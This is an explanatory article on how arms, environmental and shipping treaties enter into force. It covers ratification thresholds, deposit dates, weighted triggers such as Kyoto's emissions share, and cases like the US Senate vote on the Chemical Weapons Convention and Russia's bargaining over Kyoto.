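# Entry into Force and Provisional Application of Arms and Technology Treaties

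## What has to happen before a treaty binds the states that sign it?

A treaty enters into force when it becomes binding on the states that have consented to it. For a treaty among many states, this usually happens months or years after the signing ceremony, and sometimes never. One reason is that signing a treaty and consenting to be bound by it are normally separate acts. Another is that negotiators nearly always include a condition, or trigger, so that the treaty binds nobody until enough states, or specific states, have ratified it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, must be ratified by 44 particular states and is still not in force thirty years later.

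The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for how states make treaties. Most of its provisions on starting dates are defaults that apply only where negotiators have not written something else. States adopted the Convention itself on 22 May 1969, but it needed 35 ratifications and did not enter into force until 27 January 1980. It had 118 parties in April 2026, according to the United Nations depositary record.

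The High Seas Treaty is more recent and easier to follow from stage to stage. It is an agreement to protect marine life in the two-thirds of the ocean outside any country's jurisdiction. It does not concern arms, but its final clauses (the closing articles on signature, ratification and entry into force) are of a common type, and the dates on which states acted under them are public.

### From an agreed text to a deposited document

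Adoption comes first: the negotiating states settle the wording. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention every state that took part must agree, except at an international conference, where two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough unless the same majority picks another rule. Adoption produces a final text. It does not commit any government to carrying that text out. Governments adopted the High Seas Treaty on 19 June 2023, after nearly two decades of talks by the count in IISD's *With 60 Ratifications, BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026*. (IISD is the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a research organisation; BBNJ, for "biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction", is the treaty's official short name.)

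Then the treaty opens for signature. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign without special authorisation. Anyone else needs "full powers", a document in which the state authorises that person to act for it. *BBNJ Briefing 1* (2025), a Commonwealth Secretariat guide to joining the High Seas Treaty, says governments can find a model in the UN's Treaty Handbook. The High Seas Treaty was open for signature from 20 September 2023 to 20 September 2025 and received 145 signatures.

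The effect of a signature depends on the treaty. Under Article 12 of the Vienna Convention, signature alone can express a state's consent to be bound if the negotiators agreed to that. Large multilateral treaties more often make signature subject to ratification. A state that has only signed such a treaty must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, under Article 18, but it does not yet have to do what the treaty requires of its parties.

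Between signature and ratification, most governments need approval at home, typically from a parliament. People call the parliamentary vote "ratification" too, but in the Vienna Convention the word means only the international act by which a state establishes its consent to be bound towards other states. *Benefits of becoming party to the BBNJ Agreement*, a United Nations guide for governments, makes the same distinction: each country's own procedures govern the domestic act, which does not make the country a party.

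The United States completed both steps within two days when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 ban on chemical arms. According to *Article XX* (Pearson and Sims, 1999), a study of entry-into-force clauses, the Senate gave its consent on 24 April 1997 and the United States ratified on 25 April, four days before the convention entered into force. One of the Senate's conditions required the president to certify, before the United States ratified, that no sample collected by inspectors on American soil would go to a foreign laboratory for analysis. The domestic stage can therefore change the terms on which a government is willing to ratify, as well as delay ratification. A favourable vote does not guarantee a quick ratification, since the Vienna Convention sets no deadline for the international act that follows.

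A state that never signed a treaty can still join by accession, a single step with the same effect as signature plus ratification. Japan joined the High Seas Treaty this way in December 2025. A state's consent normally counts from the day it deposits a formal instrument of ratification or accession with the treaty's depositary. The depositary for the High Seas Treaty is the UN Secretary-General, so a state's consent counts from the day its instrument reaches the United Nations, even if its parliament approved the treaty months earlier.

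Even after deposit, a state may have to wait for the treaty to enter into force. The Vienna Convention calls a state that has consented to be bound a "contracting state", whether or not the treaty is in force, and a "party" once the treaty is in force for that state. News reports rarely distinguish between the two terms.

### The rules of Article 24

Article 24 of the Vienna Convention governs entry into force, in four short paragraphs.

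Under paragraph 1, a treaty enters into force in the manner and on the date that its text specifies or that the negotiating states otherwise agree. Drafters can therefore make entry into force depend on almost any condition.

Under paragraph 2, a treaty with no such clause or agreement enters into force once *all* the negotiating states have consented, meaning every state that took part in drawing up and adopting the text. This is sensible for a pact among three neighbours, since none of them has to perform before the others have committed themselves, but it would give every state at a 150-state conference a veto. If this rule had applied to the High Seas Treaty, the treaty would still not have been in force in July 2026, because the United States, which had helped to negotiate it, had signed but not ratified it.

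Under paragraph 3, a state that consents after the treaty is already in force is bound from the day its consent takes effect, unless the treaty provides otherwise. A multilateral treaty can therefore have a general date of entry into force and a separate date for each state that joins later.

Under paragraph 4, the clauses needed before a treaty enters into force apply from the adoption of its text. These include the clauses on how states consent, on reservations (statements by which a state excludes or modifies a provision for itself), on the depositary's functions and on the starting date. Without this rule, the article on entry into force would have no legal effect until the treaty was in force, so the treaty could never start. The rule allowed the UN Secretary-General to accept Palau's ratification of the High Seas Treaty, the first, on 22 January 2024 and count it towards the required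 total almost two years before the treaty entered into force.

### Working out a date

Under Article 68, the High Seas Treaty enters into force 120 days after the sixtieth ratification is deposited. i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reproduces the article.

Morocco and Sierra Leone both deposited their instruments on 19 September 2025, bringing the total to 60. The date 120 days later is 17 January 2026. The UN published the same date on the day of the deposits, in *Marine Biodiversity Treaty to Enter into Force in January 2026* (2025).

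Reports differ on which deposit was the sixtieth because some count the European Union, which ratified in its own right in May 2025. Mishra (2025), in *UN 'high seas' treaty clears ratification threshold*, called Morocco and Sierra Leone the 60th and 61st parties. Under Article 68, the EU's instrument does not add to those of its member states, but IFAW warns journalists in *Global momentum carries High Seas Treaty to historic entry into force* that the UN's total includes it. A Dutch government table, Verdragenbank's *Agreement under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, shows that, without the EU, 58 states had deposited before 19 September and exactly 60 by the end of that day. The treaty's start date is the same on either count only because Morocco and Sierra Leone deposited on the same day. If they had acted a month apart, excluding the EU would have delayed the start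 by a month.

If a state deposits its instrument after the sixtieth has been deposited, the High Seas Treaty binds it 30 days later, rather than on the same day as under the Vienna Convention's default rule. The treaty cannot bind any state before it enters into force. The dates in the Dutch table follow this rule exactly.

| State | Deposit | Thirtieth day after deposit | Treaty binds the state from |
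|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 16 December 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 17 January 2026 |
| Ecuador | 22 December 2025 | 21 January 2026 | 21 January 2026 |
| United Kingdom | 10 July 2026 | 9 August 2026 | 9 August 2026 |

Brazil's thirty-day waiting period ended two days before the treaty entered into force, so the treaty took effect for Brazil on the same day as for the earlier states. Ecuador had to wait four days longer. IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force* reported 83 parties on 17 January 2026. The Dutch table also lists 83 states, excluding the EU, that had deposited their instruments by that day, but the treaty was in force for only 79 of them. Ecuador, Ghana, Qatar and Türkiye had consented to be bound but were still waiting, so they were contracting states and not yet parties.

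The 30-day wait can keep a state from voting at the start of the treaty's first conference of the parties. The conference opens in New York on 11 January 2027, according to the United Nations page on the agreement. Under the 30-day rule, a state must deposit by 12 December 2026 to be a party when it begins. The conference will decide on institutions and operating rules, and only states that have ratified can vote, as High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026) points out. South Africa signed in June 2025 and urged others to ratify quickly, but it had still not ratified in late November 2026. Walters (2026), in *SA risks being benched as world decides who controls the high seas*, expected it to miss the chance to vote at the opening.

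### Four choices for the drafter

Since Article 24 leaves the trigger to the negotiators, somebody has to write one. Whoever does so has to settle four things.

Among the treaties that Pearson and Sims compare, the number of ratifications needed for entry into force ranges from three, for the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, to 65, for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

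Treaties differ in which states must ratify them before they enter into force. The High Seas Treaty requires ratification by any 60 states. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 needed 22 ratifications, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union. The test ban treaty requires ratification by all 44 states on its list, no matter how many others ratify.

Treaties differ in how long they take to enter into force once enough states have ratified them. The Biological Weapons Convention had no delay and could start as soon as the required ratifications were in. The Chemical Weapons Convention could enter into force only 180 days after the 65th ratification, and no earlier than two years after it opened for signature in January 1993. The two years ended in January 1995, but the 65th ratification came only on 31 October 1996, so the convention entered into force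 on 29 April 1997. A delay gives governments time to pass laws and a new organisation time to prepare, though perhaps not enough. Pearson and Sims note that the chemical weapons inspectorate could not take on its permanent staff before entry into force, and the convention's own deadlines then filled its first months with work. A delay also gives other states a last chance to join before the treaty takes effect. Twenty-three more states ratified or acceded to the High Seas Treaty during its 120-day delay.

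Drafters also decide what happens between signature and entry into force. If they make no interim arrangements, signatories owe little beyond the duty in Article 18 of the Vienna Convention not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Drafters can also allow states to apply the treaty provisionally, as Article 25 permits, or have an interim body prepare for its entry into force. The High Seas Treaty had both. States could opt into provisional application by written notice, and the UN General Assembly created a preparatory commission in April 2024. These arrangements matter less when a treaty requires few ratifications, names no states that must ratify and sets a short delay, because the interval may then last only a year or two. If entry into force depends on a state that refuses to ratify, the interim arrangements may be the only ones that ever apply.

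Two states are enough to make a treaty, so a drafter could let a multilateral one start with the first two ratifications. For the High Seas Treaty those came from Palau and Chile, the second on 20 February 2024, and with the same 120-day delay the treaty would have begun on 19 June 2024. The two countries would have had to finance its institutions between them and could have written the operating rules for everyone who joined later, while every other country's ships carried on as before. In an arms treaty the first two would be worse off, because they would be giving up a weapon that their rivals still held. Each government would then have a reason to let others go first. A threshold removes much of that reason, because a government that ratifies early is not bound until a certain number of others have ratified too. Pearson and Sims describe the usual aim more modestly, as a reasonable number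 of parties to start from on the way to universal membership. But each additional ratification required is one more to wait for, and they saw no reason to require many where going first brings little disadvantage. They recommended 20 for a proposed protocol to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, whose basic ban was already in force.

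## How many ratifications do arms treaties require, and what does the number change?

Pearson and Sims expected their protocol to enter into force much sooner with a threshold of 20 ratifications than with one of 65. The record of arms treaties since 1993 only partly supports this. Each of the five treaties below has a count threshold, meaning it needed a fixed number of ratifications, which could come from any states.

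| Treaty | Ratifications required | Opened for signature | Threshold met | Entry into force | Full months from opening to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 65 | 13 January 1993 | 31 October 1996 | 29 April 1997 | 51 |
| Mine Ban Convention | 40 | 3 December 1997 | 16 September 1998 | 1 March 1999 | 14 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 30 | 3 December 2008 | 16 February 2010 | 1 August 2010 | 19 |
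| Arms Trade Treaty | 50 | 3 June 2013 | 25 September 2014 | 24 December 2014 | 18 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 50 | 20 September 2017 | 24 October 2020 | 22 January 2021 | 40 |

The waiting time does not closely follow the number of ratifications required, although the highest threshold did produce the longest wait. The Mine Ban Convention needed ten more ratifications than the ban on cluster munitions (weapons that scatter many small bombs) but took five months less to enter into force. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, and the nuclear weapons prohibition both required 50 ratifications followed by 90 days, but the first took 18 months to enter into force and the second took 40.

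Governments ratified the treaties at different rates. The Mine Ban Convention collected more than four ratifications a month until it reached its threshold, while the chemical and nuclear weapons treaties each collected fewer than three every two months. The chemical convention was slower partly because of the work involved. A state needed laws and a national authority ready for reporting and inspections by the day the convention bound it, whereas the Mine Ban Convention set up no inspectorate. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), calls the chemical convention's demands unprecedented in arms control.

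Pearson and Sims give the total number of ratifications of the Chemical Weapons Convention at half-year intervals, which makes it possible to estimate when the convention would have entered into force with a lower threshold. The total was 20 in January 1995, two years after the convention opened for signature. With a threshold of 20 and the same 180-day delay, the convention would have entered into force by mid-July 1995, more than 21 months earlier than it did. With a threshold of 40, it would have entered into force between January and July 1996. These dates are rough because they assume that governments would have ratified at the same pace whatever the threshold.

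The United States and Russia, the only two states that had declared chemical weapons stockpiles, would have been outside the convention on any of those dates, and they were still outside when the sixty-fifth ratification arrived. Pearson and Sims count the United States as the 80th state to ratify and Russia as the 104th, so only a threshold of 104 would have delayed entry into force until both had ratified. The 45 ratifications between 20 and 65 did bring in other important states, including the United Kingdom, which was the 51st. By September 1996 nearly all the large chemical producers apart from the United States and Russia had ratified, according to *From Trigger Point to Entry into Force*, an editorial in the bulletin of the Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological weapons. Their membership made the convention's trade rules matter more, and those rules became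 an argument in Washington the following spring.

### The chemical weapons countdown

In mid-September 1996 the convention had 63 ratifications, and the US Senate had just missed a vote scheduled for 12 September. According to *From Trigger Point to Entry into Force*, well over two-thirds of senators seemed ready to approve the convention until Robert Dole, the Republican candidate for president, sent the majority leader a letter with conditions that nobody could meet. Republican supporters then had to choose between voting no and embarrassing their own candidate, and the White House asked for a postponement. Spring (1997), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, says more bluntly that the administration asked for the delay because it expected to lose. Both accounts can be true if the letter changed enough votes.

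Russia's main difficulty was money. President Yeltsin's government supported the convention but had not yet sent it to the Duma, the lower house of parliament. Russia held about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and its government estimated that destroying them would cost $3.3 billion.

Hungary deposited the sixty-fifth ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention on 31 October 1996, which set its entry into force for 29 April 1997. Until then, senators who opposed the convention could hope that American absence would discourage other governments from ratifying it and keep it from taking effect. Afterward, the convention would take effect regardless, and the Senate was deciding only whether the United States would be a party to it.

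Supporters of ratification spent the next six months describing what the United States would lose by staying out, including influence. The convention created an organisation in The Hague to run inspections, with an Executive Council of 41 members elected from among the parties. Under the treaty text reproduced in the US Department of State's *Article VIII The Organization*, ten seats go to the group of "Western European and other States", and five of those ten go as a rule to the countries in the group with the largest chemical industries. The United States could count on one of those five if it ratified. In Disarmament Diplomacy's *Chemical Weapons Convention to enter into force in April 1997* (1996), a State Department spokesman promises a council seat if the Senate acts promptly, and warns that a United States that joined late would have to live with decisions made without it. Article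 VIII also reserves the posts of director-general, inspector and other professional staff for citizens of the parties.

Staying outside the convention also meant losing trade. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers substances with almost no use except in weapons, which parties may trade only with one another and in small amounts. Schedule 2 covers key ingredients of weapons that also have commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk. In Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Ratifies CWC* (1997), a collection of statements from the debate, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright puts the American chemical industry's loss at $600 million in business a year.

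The treaty text makes that loss look less immediate than it sounded. FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* forbids parties to trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties, but only from three years after entry into force, which meant April 2000. During those three years, a party had to obtain a certificate of peaceful use before selling these chemicals to a non-party, but not before buying them from one. The ban would have affected American exporters mainly from 2000, unless foreign customers changed suppliers early as a precaution.

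Spring objected that the deadline was artificial because the United States could ratify whenever it liked. This was legally correct. The US Department of State's *Article XXI Entry into Force* shows that latecomers faced only a 30-day wait, the same as under the High Seas Treaty. But the wait mattered in May 1997 because the first conference of the parties was due to open on 6 May to elect the Executive Council, choose the director-general and approve rules that a preparatory commission had been drafting since 1993. A state that deposited its ratification by 28 April would be a party from the first day, while one that deposited on 30 April would become a party on 30 May, more than three weeks after the conference had opened. Exclusion from the Council would not have lasted long, since 20 of its first 41 members received one-year terms and their seats came up again in 1998. If the Senate waited,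 the United States risked losing a say in the founding decisions and perhaps a year on the Council.

The United States also risked embarrassment. Stephen Ledogar, the American ambassador to the disarmament talks in Geneva, spoke of other governments' sense of betrayal and said he would be appalled to see his country classed with rogue states.

On 24 April the Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the required two-thirds, in time for the United States to ratify before the convention entered into force. Besides the deadline, other factors favored approval. The election was over, and the administration had made concessions. According to Clinton's *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the resolution carried 28 conditions. Trent Lott, the majority leader, announced his support only on the night of the vote, after Clinton had promised to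 be ready to withdraw if vital national security interests required it. Even then, Lott thought the country would be only "marginally better off" inside the convention, but he also said that failing to ratify would do lasting damage because two presidents had committed the United States to it. With a margin of seven votes, the deadline could have decided the result by moving a handful of senators, but the public statements do not separate its effect from that of the concessions.

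Russia faced the same date and most of the same penalties. Parties had ten years from the convention's entry into force to destroy their stockpiles, so joining late would also leave Russia less time to do so, a penalty that hardly affected the United States. The Duma nevertheless voted on 25 April to postpone ratification until later in the year, citing "very difficult economic conditions", RFE/RL (1997) reported. Russia ratified on 5 November 1997, a little over six months after the convention entered into force.

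The effect on other governments is easier to see in the totals. Pearson and Sims show between 10 and 16 new ratifications in each half-year from January 1995 to January 1997, and then 30 in the next. SIPRI counted 74 states on 15 April 1997. When the convention entered into force two weeks later, there were 80 by Pearson and Sims's count and 87 by others. In September 1996 the Harvard Sussex editorial had named China, Iran and Pakistan as signatories whose participation was particularly important for security, and had predicted that the incentives for joining and the penalties for staying out would draw more states in. All three ratified before the end of 1997. Some of these governments would have ratified around then anyway, but a jump to 30 just as the start date approached and passed is hard to attribute to chance. Some states still held out, including Syria, which did not join until 2013.

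### A ban without the states that have the weapon

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its parties to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Honduras supplied the fiftieth ratification on 24 October 2020. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations, and none had signed by late 2026.

A higher threshold would not have changed this, because 184 of the United Nations' 193 members have no nuclear weapons and could meet any threshold up to 184 on their own. If the treaty had required 65 ratifications, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, it would have entered into force later with the same kind of membership.

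Nearly all the states that joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had already made its central promise, never to acquire nuclear weapons, when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The newer treaty adds duties. A party may not host another state's nuclear weapons or help anyone do what the treaty bans, and it must assist people under its jurisdiction whom nuclear use or testing has harmed. Those duties weigh most on countries that rely on a nuclear-armed ally for their defence, and no member of NATO has joined. The states that did join risked little by going early because they were not disarming while a rival stayed armed, so a threshold of 20 ratifications would have been safe for them, as the actual threshold of 50 was.

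The treaty also puts little pressure on outsiders. It has no equivalent of the Schedule 2 trade ban, and states that have not joined may attend its meetings as observers. Its supporters expect it to work by stigma, making nuclear weapons harder to defend in public as membership grows. No nuclear-armed state has joined in the nearly six years since the treaty entered into force. That is a short time to judge a change in attitudes, but the first possessor of chemical weapons to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention did so before it entered into force.

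### Do drafters ask for more when more is at stake?

The drafters of the nuclear prohibition treaty could have required ratification by particular nuclear-armed states, but that would have given each of those states a veto over its entry into force. In *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds*, an undergraduate paper from Temple University, Diallo (2014) looked for a pattern in when drafters impose such conditions. Diallo hypothesized that they do so where free-riding is a danger, that is, where a state can benefit from other states' restraint without restraining itself.

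Diallo collected 74 multilateral treaties: 21 on the environment, 21 on human rights, 20 on security and 12 on economic matters. Diallo drew the first three groups at random from longer lists, and the economic group included every suitable treaty Diallo could find. A treaty scored 0 if it required only a certain number of ratifications, and 1 if it needed ratification by specific states or by members of an economic, geographic or other group.

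Only one of the 21 human rights treaties scored 1, a much lower share than in the other three subjects. All six trade agreements in the economic group scored 1, and nearly all the security treaties that did so dealt with nuclear weapons or nuclear testing. Diallo's explanation is that a government that mistreats its own citizens does not usually harm other states materially, so they have little reason to wait for it before committing themselves, whereas a nuclear-armed state that stays outside a test ban does threaten them.

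The explanation is plausible, but the study is a weak test of it. Before coding the treaties, Diallo expected human rights to be one of the two highest-scoring subjects, and argued that human rights treaties involve little free-riding only after seeing the result. Diallo also used each treaty's subject as a proxy for free-riding instead of measuring it directly. A treaty's date may also matter. Pearson and Sims list six treaties from 1963 to 1972, most of them on arms, that all required ratification by the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union. These three governments were also joint depositaries, an arrangement meant to avoid Cold War disputes over diplomatic recognition, which drafters later abandoned. If the security group includes many treaties from that period, its high score partly reflects the drafting practices of the time. Diallo also acknowledges that the sample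 is small and that three treaties were hard to classify.

The study provides no evidence on the effect of requiring more or fewer ratifications. All five treaties in the table above would score 0, although one needed 30 ratifications and another 65. Apart from a case study of the test ban, Diallo examined only what drafters wrote. The study also did not compare how treaties with low and high scores fared afterwards.

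### When a low number brings holdouts in

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that a treaty can start without the most important states and then attract them, but its circumstances were unusual. Both possessors had signed it, and both governments said they wanted to ratify. The convention gave its members votes, jobs and markets that outsiders could not fully share. It also required the United States to give up little that it still meant to keep. American law already required the country to destroy its chemical weapons by 2004 whatever happened to the convention, and the army had been destroying them on an industrial scale since 1990. Colin Powell, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the public that the convention affected no Defense Department programme. The senators who voted against it doubted that inspectors could catch cheats or that anyone would punish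 them. The start date therefore persuaded a government that was already close to joining, which is much weaker evidence that a start date could persuade a state to surrender a weapon it wants.

The Mine Ban Convention needed fewer ratifications and entered into force more quickly, but it has been less successful at attracting the large military powers. More than 120 states signed it in December 1997, but Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) still lists the United States among the major countries that have declined to. Russia and China have not joined either. The convention forbids its members to sell mines to anybody, but it does not restrict their other trade with countries that stay out, so a government that wants to keep its mines faces little consequence beyond criticism. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all left the convention between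 December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia, which had never accepted the ban.

Before settling on a number, a drafter can check whether the states without the weapon could meet the threshold alone. States without chemical weapons could reach 65, and states without nuclear weapons could reach 50 with more than a hundred to spare. If so, the number determines when the treaty starts and how many states share its costs at the beginning. Whether the holdouts follow depends on what the treaty withholds from them once it is in force, and on how much they would have to give up to get it. A low number is a good choice if early members lose nothing by going first, or if they control something the holdouts need. But if the members' safety depends on what a rival does, a low number can bind them while the rival stays free. Cautious governments will see that and leave ratification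 to states with nothing to disarm.

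## How can a treaty count capability instead of counting states?

To keep a treaty from entering into force without the states that matter most, drafters can set a weighted threshold, which requires the ratifying states to hold a minimum share of whatever the treaty regulates. The best-known examples concern pollution and shipping, and all of them also require a minimum number of states, so that two or three large states cannot bring the treaty into force by themselves.

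| Treaty | Minimum number | Minimum share | Start | Adoption | Entry into force | Full months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ozone-depleting chemicals) | 11 states or regional organisations | Two-thirds of estimated world consumption of those chemicals in 1986 | 1 January 1989, or 90th day after the conditions hold, if later | September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | 15 |
| Kyoto Protocol (greenhouse gases) | 55 parties to the UN climate convention | 55% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | 90th day | December 1997 | 16 February 2005 | 86 |
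| Paris Agreement (greenhouse gases) | 55 parties to the UN climate convention | An estimated 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | 30th day | December 2015 | 4 November 2016 | 10 |
| Ballast Water Management Convention | 30 states | 35% of world merchant tonnage | 12 months | February 2004 | 8 September 2017 | 162 |
| Hong Kong Convention (ship recycling) | 15 states | 40% of world merchant tonnage, plus a condition on recycling | 24 months | May 2009 | 26 June 2025 | 193 |

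The Montreal formula, which UNEP's *Article 16* gives in full, combined the threshold with a calendar date and required the protocol's parent convention on the ozone layer to have enough ratifications. Because the date was set at adoption, governments knew when they had to be ready, and enough of them ratified in time for the protocol to start on that date. The two shipping conventions required the smallest shares and took by far the longest to enter into force.

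### Who can block a weighted threshold?

Let T be the share that a treaty requires and s the share that one state holds, both as fractions of the total. If every other state ratifies, those states hold 1 − s between them. The treaty cannot start without the remaining state exactly when that is less than T:

T > 1 − s

A state has a veto if its share is larger than 1 − T, where T is the share required for entry into force. For the Montreal Protocol that meant more than a third of world consumption, and for Kyoto and Paris more than 45% of the relevant emissions. For the ballast water convention it meant more than 65% of the world's merchant tonnage, which no country comes near. That convention still took thirteen and a half years to enter into force because most governments were in no hurry, and the veto test only identifies states that could block a treaty when all the others are ready to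 join.

Kyoto shows what happens when some of the others are unwilling. Only emissions from the industrialised countries listed in Annex I of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), including those of the former Soviet bloc, counted. According to the table in the UNFCCC's *Decisions Adopted by the Conference of the Parties* (1997), the United States had 36.1% of the total, Russia 17.4%, Japan 8.5% and Germany 7.4%. The United States could not block entry into force alone because its share was below 45%.

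If states with a combined share r have already refused, the test becomes T > 1 − r − s. President George W. Bush withdrew American support for the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, which raised r to 0.361.

| States refusing | Share still available | Margin above 55% | Single states that could then block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 45 points | None |
| United States | 63.9% | 8.9 points | Russia |
| United States and Australia | 61.8% | 6.8 points | Russia, Japan, Germany |

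If only the United States had stayed out, Japan would have fallen just short of a veto, because the remaining countries would have held 55.3% without it. But Australia did not ratify until December 2007, and without its 2.1%, the treaty needed Japan and Germany too. Both had ratified by early June 2002, according to the United Nations depositary record, so only Russia could still bargain.

Iceland became the fifty-fifth party to the Kyoto Protocol on 23 May 2002. If the protocol had needed only 55 ratifications, it would have entered into force that August. Only three of the 55, Iceland, the Czech Republic and Romania, had emissions that counted in the formula, and together they accounted for about 2.5% of the counted total. The fifteen members of the European Union ratified eight days later and added another 24%. By the autumn of 2004 the total was about 44% and had hardly changed for more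 than a year.

### What Russia did with its veto

Ratifying the Kyoto Protocol would have required little of Russia. Its target was to keep emissions at their 1990 level, and they had fallen by about 30% between 1990 and 2000 as Soviet-era industry collapsed. Russia could expect to sell its unused allowance to other countries, although the American withdrawal had removed the largest likely buyer. Henry and Sundstrom (2007) conclude in *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol* that Russia took so long to ratify because President Putin kept other governments uncertain of his decision in order to obtain rewards from them.

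In October 2001 Russia and the EU announced that they would work towards early ratification of the Kyoto Protocol. In September 2002 the Russian prime minister said that Russia would ratify it "in the very near future". A year later Putin opened a climate conference in Moscow, which the organisers had intended as the protocol's first meeting of parties, but he gave no date for ratification. His economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, warned the conference that the protocol would doom Russia to poverty. Douma and Ratsiborinskaya, in *The Russian Federation and the Kyoto Protocol*, think this hostility was in all likelihood a bargaining tactic. They cite Günter Verheugen, a European commissioner, who told a German parliamentary committee in January 2004 that Russia seemed to want easier terms for joining the World Trade Organization in return for ratifying.

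The main obstacle in the WTO talks was the low price of gas inside Russia, which the EU considered unfair to its own industry. In April 2004 Aslund (2004), a Russia specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, suggested that Kyoto could be the key to settling the dispute. The two sides reached a deal on 21 May. According to European Sources Online, the EU in effect dropped its demand that Russian domestic gas prices rise to export levels, and let Russia keep its fees on foreign airlines flying over Siberia until 2013. Putin said the same day that the EU had "met us halfway" and that Russia would speed up ratification, the German broadcaster DW reported. The lower house approved it by 334 to 73 in October, and Russia deposited its instrument of ratification on 18 November 2004.

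Putin also said the two issues were not linked, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *EU backs Russia's WTO bid*. The sequence of events makes that hard to believe, but it does not show how much of the trade deal was given in return for Kyoto. The EU might have settled for similar terms anyway. Henry and Sundstrom also give weight to a real dispute among Putin's advisers and to a wish to look cooperative abroad. At the least, the threshold let Russia get something in return for a step that was probably already in its interest.

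### What the formula measures

Russia's leverage depended heavily on whose emissions counted. In 2003 it produced about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide, the United States 22% and China 16%, according to World Bank figures that Douma and Ratsiborinskaya cite. If every country's emissions had counted, countries other than the United States and Russia would have held 72%, well over the 55% required, and Russia could not have blocked entry into force.

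Kyoto's narrower measure made sense because some parties had no emissions limits. China ratified in August 2002 without accepting one, and under a worldwide formula its ratification would have helped bring into force cuts that applied only to others. The Paris Agreement called for a climate pledge from every party, so it was reasonable to count every party's emissions. Wikipedia's *Paris Agreement* gives the United States and China together almost 40% of the total. If both had refused to join, the remaining states would have had just enough emissions to bring the agreement into force, but any one of them with much more than 5% could have blocked it. Both joined, and UNESCO (2016) counted 74 parties with over 58% of emissions the day after EU countries took the agreement past its threshold.

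The shipping conventions count merchant tonnage by flag, meaning the country where the owner registers the ship. That country has to enforce the rules on board, so tonnage is a fair measure of how much of the world fleet a treaty will reach. It is a poor measure of who takes ships apart. Five countries (India, Bangladesh, China, Pakistan and Turkey) did 98% of the world's ship recycling between 2011 and 2020, as IMO's *Calculation of recycling capacity for meeting the entry-into-force conditions* (2021) shows. (IMO is the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency and the depositary of both conventions.)

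The Hong Kong Convention therefore adds a condition on recycling. For each ratifying state, the depositary takes the highest annual tonnage the state recycled in the preceding ten years. These figures must total at least 3% of the tonnage of the same states' combined merchant fleets.

A state with many ships and no recycling yards makes the recycling condition harder to meet, because the condition measures recycling volume as a share of the ratifying states' combined fleets. In September 2021 the 17 ratifying states had 29.77% of world tonnage, and their recycling volume was 3.27% of their fleets. They met the recycling condition but not the tonnage condition. If a large flag state without yards had joined and raised their share of world tonnage to the required 40%, their recycling figure would have dropped to about 2.4%, which is too low to meet the recycling condition.

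Liberia, which has one of the world's largest registers and supported the convention, reportedly stayed out for this reason. Lloyd's Register's *Bangladesh puts sub-continent on notice* (2023) traces the explanation to a speaker at a 2019 shipping conference. Liberia acceded on 26 June 2023, the same day as Bangladesh, and every condition was then met, with 45.81% of tonnage and a recycling volume of 3.31%. The order in which states join does not affect the final sum, so if Bangladesh was certain to follow, Liberia could have joined years earlier without making the conditions harder to meet. If Bangladesh had not followed, Liberia's fleet would have increased the recycling volume that the convention needed from other states.

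*Bangladesh Can Redefine the Standards for Ship Recycling* (Ahmed, 2025) argues that Bangladesh was the one indispensable state and wasted its position by not asking for money to modernise its yards or easier access to European ships. Ahmed rules out China because it stopped importing ships for recycling in 2019. But the formula uses each state's best year, so China's earlier volumes would still have counted in 2023 if it had ratified. Bangladesh did get some help from Norway, which had paid about $4 million since 2015 for an IMO project that trained shipyard workers and prepared the country to join. This was far less than Russia obtained, and Bangladesh had to change a dangerous industry in return.

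### Who supplies the figures

Kyoto's emissions shares came from the countries' own reports. The UNFCCC table included only the 34 Annex I parties that had submitted a first report by 11 December 1997, the day governments adopted the protocol. Ukraine had an emissions target but no entry in the table, so its ratification in April 2004 counted toward the number of parties but not the percentage. For Paris, the convention's secretariat again published a list compiled from national reports.

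IMO relies on a private company, then called IHS Maritime & Trade, for its data on ships. The ballast water convention requires ships to treat the water they carry for balance so that it does not spread invasive species. In November 2015 Morocco, Indonesia and Ghana ratified it, which brought the total to 47 states, above the 30 required. Figures that IMO released in December suggested that these states' share of world merchant tonnage had also passed the required 35%, by a margin that Seatrade Maritime (2015) put at 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points.

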